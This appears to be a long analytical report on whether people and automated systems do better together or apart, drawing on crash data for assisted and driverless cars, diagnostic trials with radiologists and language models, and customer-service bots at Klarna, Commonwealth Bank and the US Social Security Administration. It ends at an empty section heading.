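A driver supervising an automated system is safer than a person driving alone only if the system misses few enough hazards. To estimate the threshold roughly, suppose a person driving alone fails to avoid one hazard in 1,000, and a supervising driver fails to avoid 28 percent of the hazards that the system misses, as on the test track. The driver and system together are then as safe as the person alone if the system misses one hazard in 280. They are almost three times as dangerous if it misses one in 100, and more than three times as safe if it misses one in 1,000.

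In this calculation, a driver acting as a second check always makes the pair safer than the machine alone. But the 28 percent comes from one kind of sudden hazard, and if Bainbridge is right, drivers will catch a smaller share as the system improves.

### Crashes with and without a driver

Insurers have some of the best data on level 2 cars. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studied Nissan and BMW models that buyers could order with different combinations of features. Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without them. The reduction was 54 percent for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and 62 percent for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's level 2 system.

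The last figure probably reflects something about the cars or their owners rather than a gain from level 2, although an early HLDI bulletin had concluded that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS checked whether the gap in crash rates appeared where people use the system. It was just as large on slow roads as on motorways, although below 37 mph the lane-centring part works only behind another vehicle. Rogues with the system were more likely to have good headlights, for example, and the gap was widest in the dark. On BMWs, the level 2 system had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

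These cars were between five and 11 years old when IIHS published the results, so newer systems may do better. The crash records also do not show whether the system was on at the time.

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Its latest published data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

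These are the company's own figures, but IIHS did a separate analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. About 22 percent of the 736 crashes met that standard, and Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the rate of 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers.

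| Comparison | Crashes counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue with emergency braking vs without | Front-to-rear | 49% fewer |
| Rogue with ProPILOT Assist vs without any crash avoidance | Front-to-rear | 62% fewer, apparently not because of level 2 |
| Waymo vs human drivers, 2021–24 (IIHS) | Police-reportable | 68% fewer |
| Waymo vs human drivers, to June 2026 (Waymo) | Any injury | 82% fewer |
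| Waymo vs human drivers, to June 2026 (Waymo) | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

The rows have different baselines. The Nissan rows compare similar cars with and without a feature, while the Waymo rows compare a fleet of recent cars with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to outperform. Waymo has not calculated a comparable crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

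The roads differ too, because drivers use level 2 mainly on motorways, which Waymo's human benchmark leaves out. The choice of benchmark can also change the result within a single city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions in crashes of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own estimate for San Francisco is a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses count different crashes over different years, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for which parts of a city its cars use most.

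Reporting rules make driverless cars look worse in comparisons with human drivers, because people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported while companies have to report every one. Waymo raises the human figure to correct for this, but without the correction its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. The federal regulator has collected crash reports on automated driving since 2021, but it does not require companies to report the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily.

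Driverless cars and level 2 cars also have different equipment. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for driverless cars. So part of the gap between level 2 and driverless cars comes from better equipment, and nobody knows how much comes from removing the driver.

With those limits, the evidence indicates that driverless cars are much safer than the average driver, and it shows no clear benefit from level 2 beyond what the crash-avoidance features sold with it provide. By the standard of the four comparisons, the mixed chain is probably less safe than the best all-machine chain, but there is no good evidence that it is also less safe than people driving on their own.

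### Why Google gave up on shared driving

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. John Krafcik, its chief executive at the time, told reporters in 2017 that the company had originally planned to sell a system that would drive on motorways while the person behind the wheel stood ready to take over. It tested the system on employees and filmed them in the cars. Some napped, put on makeup or played with their phones at up to 56 mph. Krafcik said they had lost track of what was happening around them, which made it hard for them to take over. The company dropped the feature and worked only on cars that need no driver.

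This account describes a small internal trial by a company that had since based its business on the alternative, and it includes no crash or reaction-time data. However, it is consistent with the later experiments.

Waymo still uses human supervision when it introduces a new vehicle. A trained specialist, whose job is to supervise, sits behind the wheel until the company is ready to remove them. In July 2026, Waymo reported that it was using specialists in its new Hyundai cars while preparing to go without them in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS analysis, 25 happened under supervision. A crash rate for the supervised miles would be the best test of what a supervisor adds, since the software is much the same, but IIHS calculated rates only for driverless operation.

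### Carmakers retreat from level 3

Several carmakers tried level 3, the stage that Google skipped, and most have since given it up. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. BMW followed in March 2024 with a €6,000 option for its 7 Series. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW's system let drivers turn to other activities on motorways with physically separated lanes at up to 60 km/h, which on a German motorway means in a traffic jam.

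S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its level 3 programme in 2025. Mercedes decided to stop offering Drive Pilot on its newest models, starting with the 2026 S-Class, according to ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*. BMW dropped its system from the 7 Series facelift in spring 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said BMW would return to level 3 if it could make money from it.

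The companies blame the small market, but the handover problem may be one reason it was small. To give a seven-second warning, a car must detect trouble about 120 metres ahead at 60 km/h and about twice as far ahead at 120 km/h. A low speed limit therefore makes the handover safer, but it also makes the product much less useful. Mercedes raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h and still withdrew. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had managed the handover problem but not solved it.

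Mercedes and BMW are now concentrating on "level 2+", according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). These systems do more of the driving than ordinary level 2, but the driver must still watch the road. For now, both carmakers have returned to the kind of system in which drivers are most likely to miss a failure that triggers no alert.

### The case for keeping the driver

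Some of the most successful automation in cars leaves the person driving. Emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent, so the driver stays attentive while the machine watches constantly. This reverses the roles of level 2, where the person monitors the machine. In the insurers' studies, these features greatly reduced front-to-rear crashes. HLDI also found that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 percent lower for Rogues with these features and 13 percent lower for BMWs and Minis.

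Sharing control can also help drivers everywhere. Waymo serves the public in only a little over ten cities, and it has not shown in any of them how its cars cope with regular heavy snow.

Level 2 systems themselves could improve. *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, published by Autobody News, describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose systems let them nudge the wheel without switching off the automation were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel in stressful situations. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a crash rate. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, only one of the systems tested was rated acceptable for keeping drivers attentive, and most were rated poor.

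### Air France 447 and the head-up display

Pilots train far more than drivers and usually have more time to react, but they can still fail at a handover. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, as designed. One of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

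The sensors gave wrong readings for only about a minute. French accident investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the plane manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, quote the historian David Mindell, who describes at least 19 warning and caution messages and says the crew could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level. The accident report described a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

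The crew had about a hundred times as much time as the average driver in a take-over experiment, but they did not understand what the plane was doing. Counting seconds does not measure that understanding. A single accident cannot show that planes would be safer without autopilots, and airlines became much safer during the decades when they automated more of the flying.

Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot that combines the plane's direction, pitch and speed in one image. The pilot keeps flying, so if the display fails during a landing, there is no sudden handover. They add that tail strikes, in which the tail hits the runway, and burst tyres are less common when pilots land with the display than when the plane lands itself.

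Autor and Manyika give no figures for that claim, so it is hard to know how reliable it is. Pilots often choose automatic landing in fog, so a fair comparison would need landings in similar weather. Tail strikes and burst tyres are also more often costly than deadly, so fewer of them would not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

The evidence from cars is more specific but concerns a different task. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, head-up displays shortened take-over times by 14.8 percent. That would cut the average time of 2.72 seconds by 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 13 metres.

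## Medical diagnosis by doctors, by AI, and by the two together

Doctors can diagnose patients without AI, and AI systems can often diagnose them without doctors. Researchers can therefore give the same cases to doctors alone, to an AI system alone, and to doctors who see the system's answers. Studies of hospital records and ports could not make this comparison. In most experiments, the AI system suggests an answer and the person makes the final decision.

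### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, covering many kinds of work, including medicine. It pools 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each of its 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

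| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse of the two alone | +1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The top row, which most accounts of the study quote, compares the pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone in each experiment. The bottom row shows that the average pair did much better than the lower scorer, so it landed between the two. When Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the combinations "often perform worse than humans alone or AI alone", they mean worse than the better of the two, though readers can easily take it to mean worse than both. The results are a reason to use the better performer alone, if a manager knows which one that is, but they do not show that mixing people and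 AI is usually the worst option.

Results varied widely around these averages. If the true differences followed a bell curve with the spread that Vaccaro and colleagues estimate, people and AI together would do worse than either alone in about one comparison in five. This figure is rough, because a few very large gains could have inflated the estimated spread.

Pairs of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when they had to choose among options or estimate a number (−0.27). They did slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. The relative skill of the two mattered even more. Pairs beat both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Diagnosis mostly involves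 choosing among options, and AI is increasingly better at it than doctors, so both patterns suggest that doctors with AI will do worse than AI alone.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the parts of the task between people and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, but three are too few to establish a gain.

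### Why a pair usually lands in between

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and people with the AI scored 69, less than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81 percent and people with the AI scored 90, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

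Some arithmetic shows how good that judgement has to be. Suppose a person and a machine each answer a question, and the person then settles on one of the two answers. The choice matters only when exactly one of them is right. Let B be the share of cases in which both are right, h the share in which only the human is right, and m the share in which only the machine is. Then:

- the person alone scores B + h
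- the machine alone scores B + m
- the pair scores B + c × (h + m)

where c is the share of the cases that matter in which the person picks the right answer.

If the person picks by tossing a coin, c is one half and the pair scores exactly halfway between the person alone and the machine alone. The pair beats both only if the person picks better than someone who always follows the stronger of the two, and it falls below both only if the person picks worse than someone who always follows the weaker one.

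If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, people had to choose correctly in about seven in ten of the hotel reviews on which they and the AI disagreed to match the AI's accuracy. They chose correctly in about six in ten. They would have scored worse than they did unaided only if that figure had fallen below about three in ten. For the birds, they needed six in ten to match the AI and got nearly nine in ten.

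When a person chooses carelessly between their own answer and the machine's, the pair therefore tends to perform somewhere between the two. The pair usually does worse than both only if those choices are systematically wrong. It can also do worse if working with the machine makes the person's own answers worse, which the arithmetic leaves out. This happened to the inspectors who missed more defects when they thought a robot had already checked the boards.

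### Radiologists and chest X-rays

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues paid 227 professional radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely, to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. CheXpert, an AI system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these estimates and whether they saw the patient's history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results.

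Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. A mistake that all five made would count as correct.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. (Earlier drafts put the figure at two-thirds, which Autor and Manyika repeat.) Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It also made them take about 4 percent longer per patient. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, brought them about 4 percent closer to the specialists' answer.

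Autor and Manyika write that the AI reduced the radiologists' accuracy, but this was only true on average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it put the probability of a condition close to zero. They did worse when it gave a middling probability, and also in cases where they would have been confident, without help, that the condition was absent.

#### How radiologists misjudged the AI

Someone who weighs all the evidence correctly cannot, on average, do worse for having more of it. To find where the radiologists went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to their answers:

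final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

Radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own judgement. The AI's evidence is the log-odds it gives a patient minus the log-odds for patients in general. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that a patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist estimates one patient's chance of having it at 30 percent, while the AI estimates 2 percent. If the AI's evidence were entirely new, the right combined estimate would be about 7 percent. With the weights in the formula, the radiologist's final estimate is 23 percent. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's estimate automation neglect.

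Underweighting the AI cannot explain why it sometimes made diagnoses worse, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI also gives this patient a 30 percent chance, based on the same faint shadow on the X-ray. That adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at about 30 percent. But 30 percent is well above the usual 10 percent, so the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as separate support and goes up to 40 percent, which makes a good judgement worse.

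#### Giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists cannot learn to weigh the AI's estimates correctly, a hospital should give each case to either the AI or a radiologist working alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. Under this arrangement, the AI reads every X-ray first and decides the case alone if its estimate is close to zero. Otherwise, the case usually goes to a radiologist who does not see the estimate.

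The share of cases that go to people depends on the cost of missing a condition. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and did the calculation for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. If the cost is very high, people should be involved in 51 percent of cases. At the point with the fewest costly errors, the plan also saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

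The researchers calculated these gains but did not test the plan with radiologists. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI may read them differently. The calculation also covers one condition at a time, although a single X-ray can show several.

Better training could also help, but only to a limited extent. The radiologists in the experiment had already studied 50 examples of the AI's output before they started. A perfect combination of the AI's estimates and a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86 percent of radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent.

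Autor and Manyika argue instead that CheXpert failed as an aid to doctors because its developers built it to read scans as a radiologist does, so a doctor who disagreed could only accept or reject its estimate. In their view, a better tool would help the doctor find the source of the disagreement. Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from explanations, which counts somewhat against this, though an explanation on a screen offers much less than a discussion. More recent trials with language models come closer to testing the idea.

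### Sorting mammograms before anyone reads them

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas on the image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds the counts.

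| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the difference could easily be chance, although ecancer presents it as an effect of the AI. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and they did. An interim analysis had found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

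Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, most of the additional ones would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may spare those women a more serious illness later, or some of the cancers might never have caused harm. Further rounds of screening should help settle this.

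The Swedish design uses AI mainly to decide how much human attention each mammogram gets. A radiologist who receives a low-risk mammogram does not have to work out how much weight to give a probability, although the marks on the image still require some judgement. The design is more cautious than Agarwal and colleagues' plan because a person reads every image. It also takes less human time than the usual arrangement of adding AI advice to a full reading.

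The trial shows that one or two radiologists with AI find more cancers than two without it, with no more false alarms. It cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks. Gommers correctly told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, but no result from it could have, because it had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone.

### Combining the answers by formula

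Another way to avoid bad judgements about AI is to combine the answers with a formula. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. The researchers had about 40,000 answers from physicians and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

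A program matched the answers to standard medical terms, so that two names for one disease counted as the same. It then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. It multiplied the points by a weight that reflected how accurate the source had been on other cases, and added them up across the lists. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and then asthma, while a model lists a blood clot in the lung and then pneumonia. With equal weights, pneumonia gets 1.5 points, the clot 1 and asthma 0.5, so pneumonia comes first.

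One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. Groups of several physicians and models did better still. Combining diagnoses works because correct answers match, while wrong ones are spread over many diseases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first. Two models that were both wrong did so more often.

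Physicians and models still often failed on the same cases. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51 percent of all cases, but in only 30 to 38 percent of the cases that a given model missed. The gain from adding a physician was smallest for the best model, so it may be even smaller with the more capable models released since. Zöller and colleagues think the gains they measured are probably an upper limit for real clinics, because the platform's editors may have left out very common and very rare conditions.

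No doctor in this study saw a model's answer. Autor and Manyika mistakenly describe it as a test of doctors who reviewed the AI's suggestions before deciding. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did work that way, and they gained nothing from it. Zöller and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether a doctor who receives the combined list would use it well. They also suggest a cheaper version, in which a hospital asks a second doctor only if the first disagrees with the models or is unsure.

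### Trials in which doctors consult a language model

Several randomized trials have let clinicians use a language model and then decide for themselves. The most discouraging is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, and the model also did the cases alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a more structured method, in which the clinician and the AI each assessed the case and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students diagnosed three cases of joint and immune disease with or without ChatGPT-4o.

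| Trial | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians, AI gives its opinion first | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| The same trial, clinician gives an opinion first | 75% | 90% | 82% |
| Rheumatology, 68 students | 32% | Below 78% | 78% |

*The trials scored answers differently. The first row gives medians.*

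In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 closed only about a ninth of the gap between unaided physicians and the model alone. With the structured method, clinicians closed about two-thirds of the gap when the AI went first and almost half when it went second. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, as could the remaining gap between the clinicians and the AI alone.

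This supports Autor and Manyika's view that a tool designed for discussion works better, but the pairs in *From Tool to Teammate* did only about as well as a clinician who tossed a coin between their own answer and the AI's. That clinician would expect to score halfway between the two, which is 82.5 percent in that study. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the halfway point is about 83 percent, well above the 76 percent that physicians with GPT-4 achieved. The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

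The students are the exception, since they did better with the model than it did alone, despite having much less medical knowledge. But the trial used only three cases, which is too few to tell us much about the model's general ability.

AI may help most where a doctor lacks specialist knowledge. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. Their scores rose, and the differences between specialists and non-specialists were no longer significant. But the test had only seven physicians at each level of experience, so it could have missed a real difference. Seeing each case a second time may also have raised their scores.

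*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 92 physicians described how they would manage a patient's care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. In clinics where patients already wait for a doctor, the extra time makes them wait longer.

All these trials used written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) followed 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinicians worked with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so it remains unclear whether the model helped.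 There was no sign of harm. Because failures were so rare, even a useful assistant could have prevented only a few.

### Which designs beat both doctors and AI

No medical experiment that measured doctors alone, AI alone and the two together found that the pair did worse than both. Doctors who see an AI's answer before deciding usually perform somewhere between the two, and sometimes barely better than they would have alone. This arrangement loses the most accuracy compared with the AI alone when the AI is much better than the doctor, because the doctor then has to be right in a large majority of disagreements just to match it. A summary of the disagreements seems to help, but not enough for the pair to beat the AI.

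Doctors and AI together do better than either alone when a formula combines their independent answers, at least in written cases and with models from 2023 and 2024. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that sending each case to whichever of the two is better at it should also beat both. The Swedish trial is the best evidence that a related form of sorting works with real patients, but it compared the sorting only with radiologists.

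With these designs, nobody has to judge, case by case, how far to trust a machine. But they need good records of how accurate the doctors and the AI are on each kind of case, which a hospital has to keep up to date as the AI changes. They also need doctors who can still diagnose without help. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how well radiologists who read only the cases an AI passes on will read them after ten years.

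## Customer service lines

When a customer service line uses a bot, the bot answers first, by phone or chat. It resolves the requests it can, such as a change of address or a question about the next payment, and passes the rest to staff. This is similar to how the Swedish trial sorted mammograms, except that no person looks at the requests the bot resolves. Customers passed to staff may have already spent several minutes with the bot, and often have to explain the problem again.

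Few companies publish their call records, so most of what outsiders know about customer service lines comes from company announcements, unions and government auditors.

### Losing the easy calls

Suppose a line gets 100 calls a day. Staff spend four minutes on each of the 60 easy calls and 12 minutes on each of the 40 hard ones, an average of 7.2 minutes a call. If a bot takes over all the easy calls, the average rises by two-thirds, to 12 minutes, even though staff work as fast as before. A manager who judges them by average handling time might conclude that they had slowed down.

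The bot handles 60 percent of the calls but saves only a third of the minutes, because the calls left for staff are longer. If the company had just enough staff for all 720 minutes of calls and cuts their number by 60 percent, the remaining staff have 288 minutes for 480 minutes of hard calls, and can answer only 24 of the 40. The other 16 callers, all with hard problems, would have been helped before the change. Cutting staff by one-third would have matched the time saved, but a real line also needs some spare staff, because queues lengthen sharply as spare time runs out.

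Bots also fail. Suppose a quarter of the 60 easy callers get no useful answer, call back and ask for a person:

| | Calls reaching staff | Staff minutes | Average minutes per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 100 | 720 | 7.2 |
| Bot resolves every easy call | 40 | 480 | 12 |
| Bot fails 15 easy callers, who call back | 55 | 540 | 9.8 |

The bot now saves a quarter of the minutes. The company's statistics may look better than that, because the bot has "handled" 60 of the line's 115 calls, or 52 percent, but resolved the problems of only 45 callers. The total number of calls has also gone up, so a manager's report that the bot is taking calls away from staff and the staff's report that more calls are coming in can both be true in the same month.

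A bot has to be quite bad to create more work for staff than it removes. If staff need eight minutes instead of four for each caller the bot fails, because they have to correct what it said, the bot would have to fail half of the easy callers before it stopped saving staff time. In this example, cutting too many staff does much more damage than the bot's mistakes.

### Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. According to the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with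 11 before. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents.

Those figures imply about 3,300 chats a month for each of the 700 agents, or roughly three minutes of working time per chat. That could be less than 11 minutes because agents can hold several chats at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting, but the bot may also have handled mostly quick requests. If so, the fall from 11 minutes to two compares easy chats with a mixture of easy and hard ones. The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence, since customers tend to come back when a bot doesn't solve their problem, though it doesn't count those who gave up.

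In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reported. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The change was smaller than many retellings suggest, since Klarna kept its assistant and its policy of not replacing employees who left. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, it planned to recruit remote agents, on a model like Uber's, to replace the few thousand it employed through contractors.

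Siemiatkowski gave no measure of the fall in quality, so outsiders can't tell whether the bot answered badly or Klarna spent too little on the people behind it. The remark about cost points more towards underspending.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* adds that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that the bank would not be open about call volumes.

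The bank withdrew the cuts in August, while the case was still open. It told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). According to the union, managers admitted they had not allowed for a months-long increase in calls. The bank apologised to the 45 workers and let those who still wanted to leave do so with a payment.

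The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls does not seem to justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work about 1,700 hours, so each call would have to take about 50 minutes to fill that time, or 25 if staff spend only half their week on calls. Cyber Daily (2025) reported a statement in which the bank said the bot was automating simple queries, which are usually short. At 7.2 minutes each, as in the example above, 2,000 calls would fill about six jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it did not publish them or its call records.

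In this case the error was in the staffing decision. The union did not need to show that the bot worked badly, and neither side published evidence on whether it did.

### The US Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million people, and its national phone line received about 94 million calls in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Its records are much better than Klarna's or the bank's because the agency's independent inspector general audited them.

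In April 2025 the agency made an AI bot the first point of contact on its phone line. *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, from KFF Health News, cites former officials who said the previous administration had tested such a bot but held it back because they wanted to clean up its policy data first. The bot answers 74 common questions. AARP, an association for older Americans, called the line about 25 times that year. Its article *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* reports that the bot could not answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people on low incomes. A legal aid lawyer told AARP that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch but sometimes hung up on clients once it classified their question as answered.

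#### What the published wait leaves out

The Social Security Administration's main measure of its phone service is the average speed of answer, which fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 15 in fiscal 2025. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) confirmed that the agency had calculated its figures accurately and that the service had improved. It also explained that the system offers a callback when the expected wait is over five minutes. Anyone who accepts straight away counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

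In fiscal 2025, Social Security Administration staff called back 23.8 million people after an average of 109 minutes. They answered another 9.3 million who stayed on hold for an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The average wait across both groups was about 95 minutes, but it drops to about 17, close to the published figure, if the people who were called back are counted as waiting zero minutes.

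Waiting an hour for a callback is less of a nuisance than spending an hour on hold, so 95 minutes overstates the burden, but zero understates it by more. The agency gives callers no estimate of when it will call back, and it cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of the day. About 25 million calls ended without service, and neither average includes their waits.

A draft of the audit did include a total wait time, which ranged from 46 minutes to over two hours during 2025. Someone deleted that figure after the agency reviewed the draft, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Security News (2026), a blog. The agency had already removed most of its wait times from its website in July 2025. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that the figures might discourage people from calling.

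The agency has also changed the baseline for its comparisons. Its anniversary release in May 2026 gave the fiscal 2024 figure as 42 minutes, and in August the Social Security Administration (2026) gave it as 34. In October the agency compared its results with 28 minutes for the same year, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). In the audit, 42 minutes is the peak for a single month, and in the agency's own table, 34 minutes is the average for October to April.

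The agency's count of calls handled by automation has a similar weakness. Until April 2025, the system counted each answer the machine gave, so a caller who asked two questions counted twice. The agency's totals average about 3.5 million automated calls a month before the correction and 2 million after it. No one knows how many of those callers got what they needed, because only people who speak to an employee can take the survey at the end of the call. From May to September, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system without completing anything, while the agency counted about 10 million as served by it.

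#### The bot or the staff

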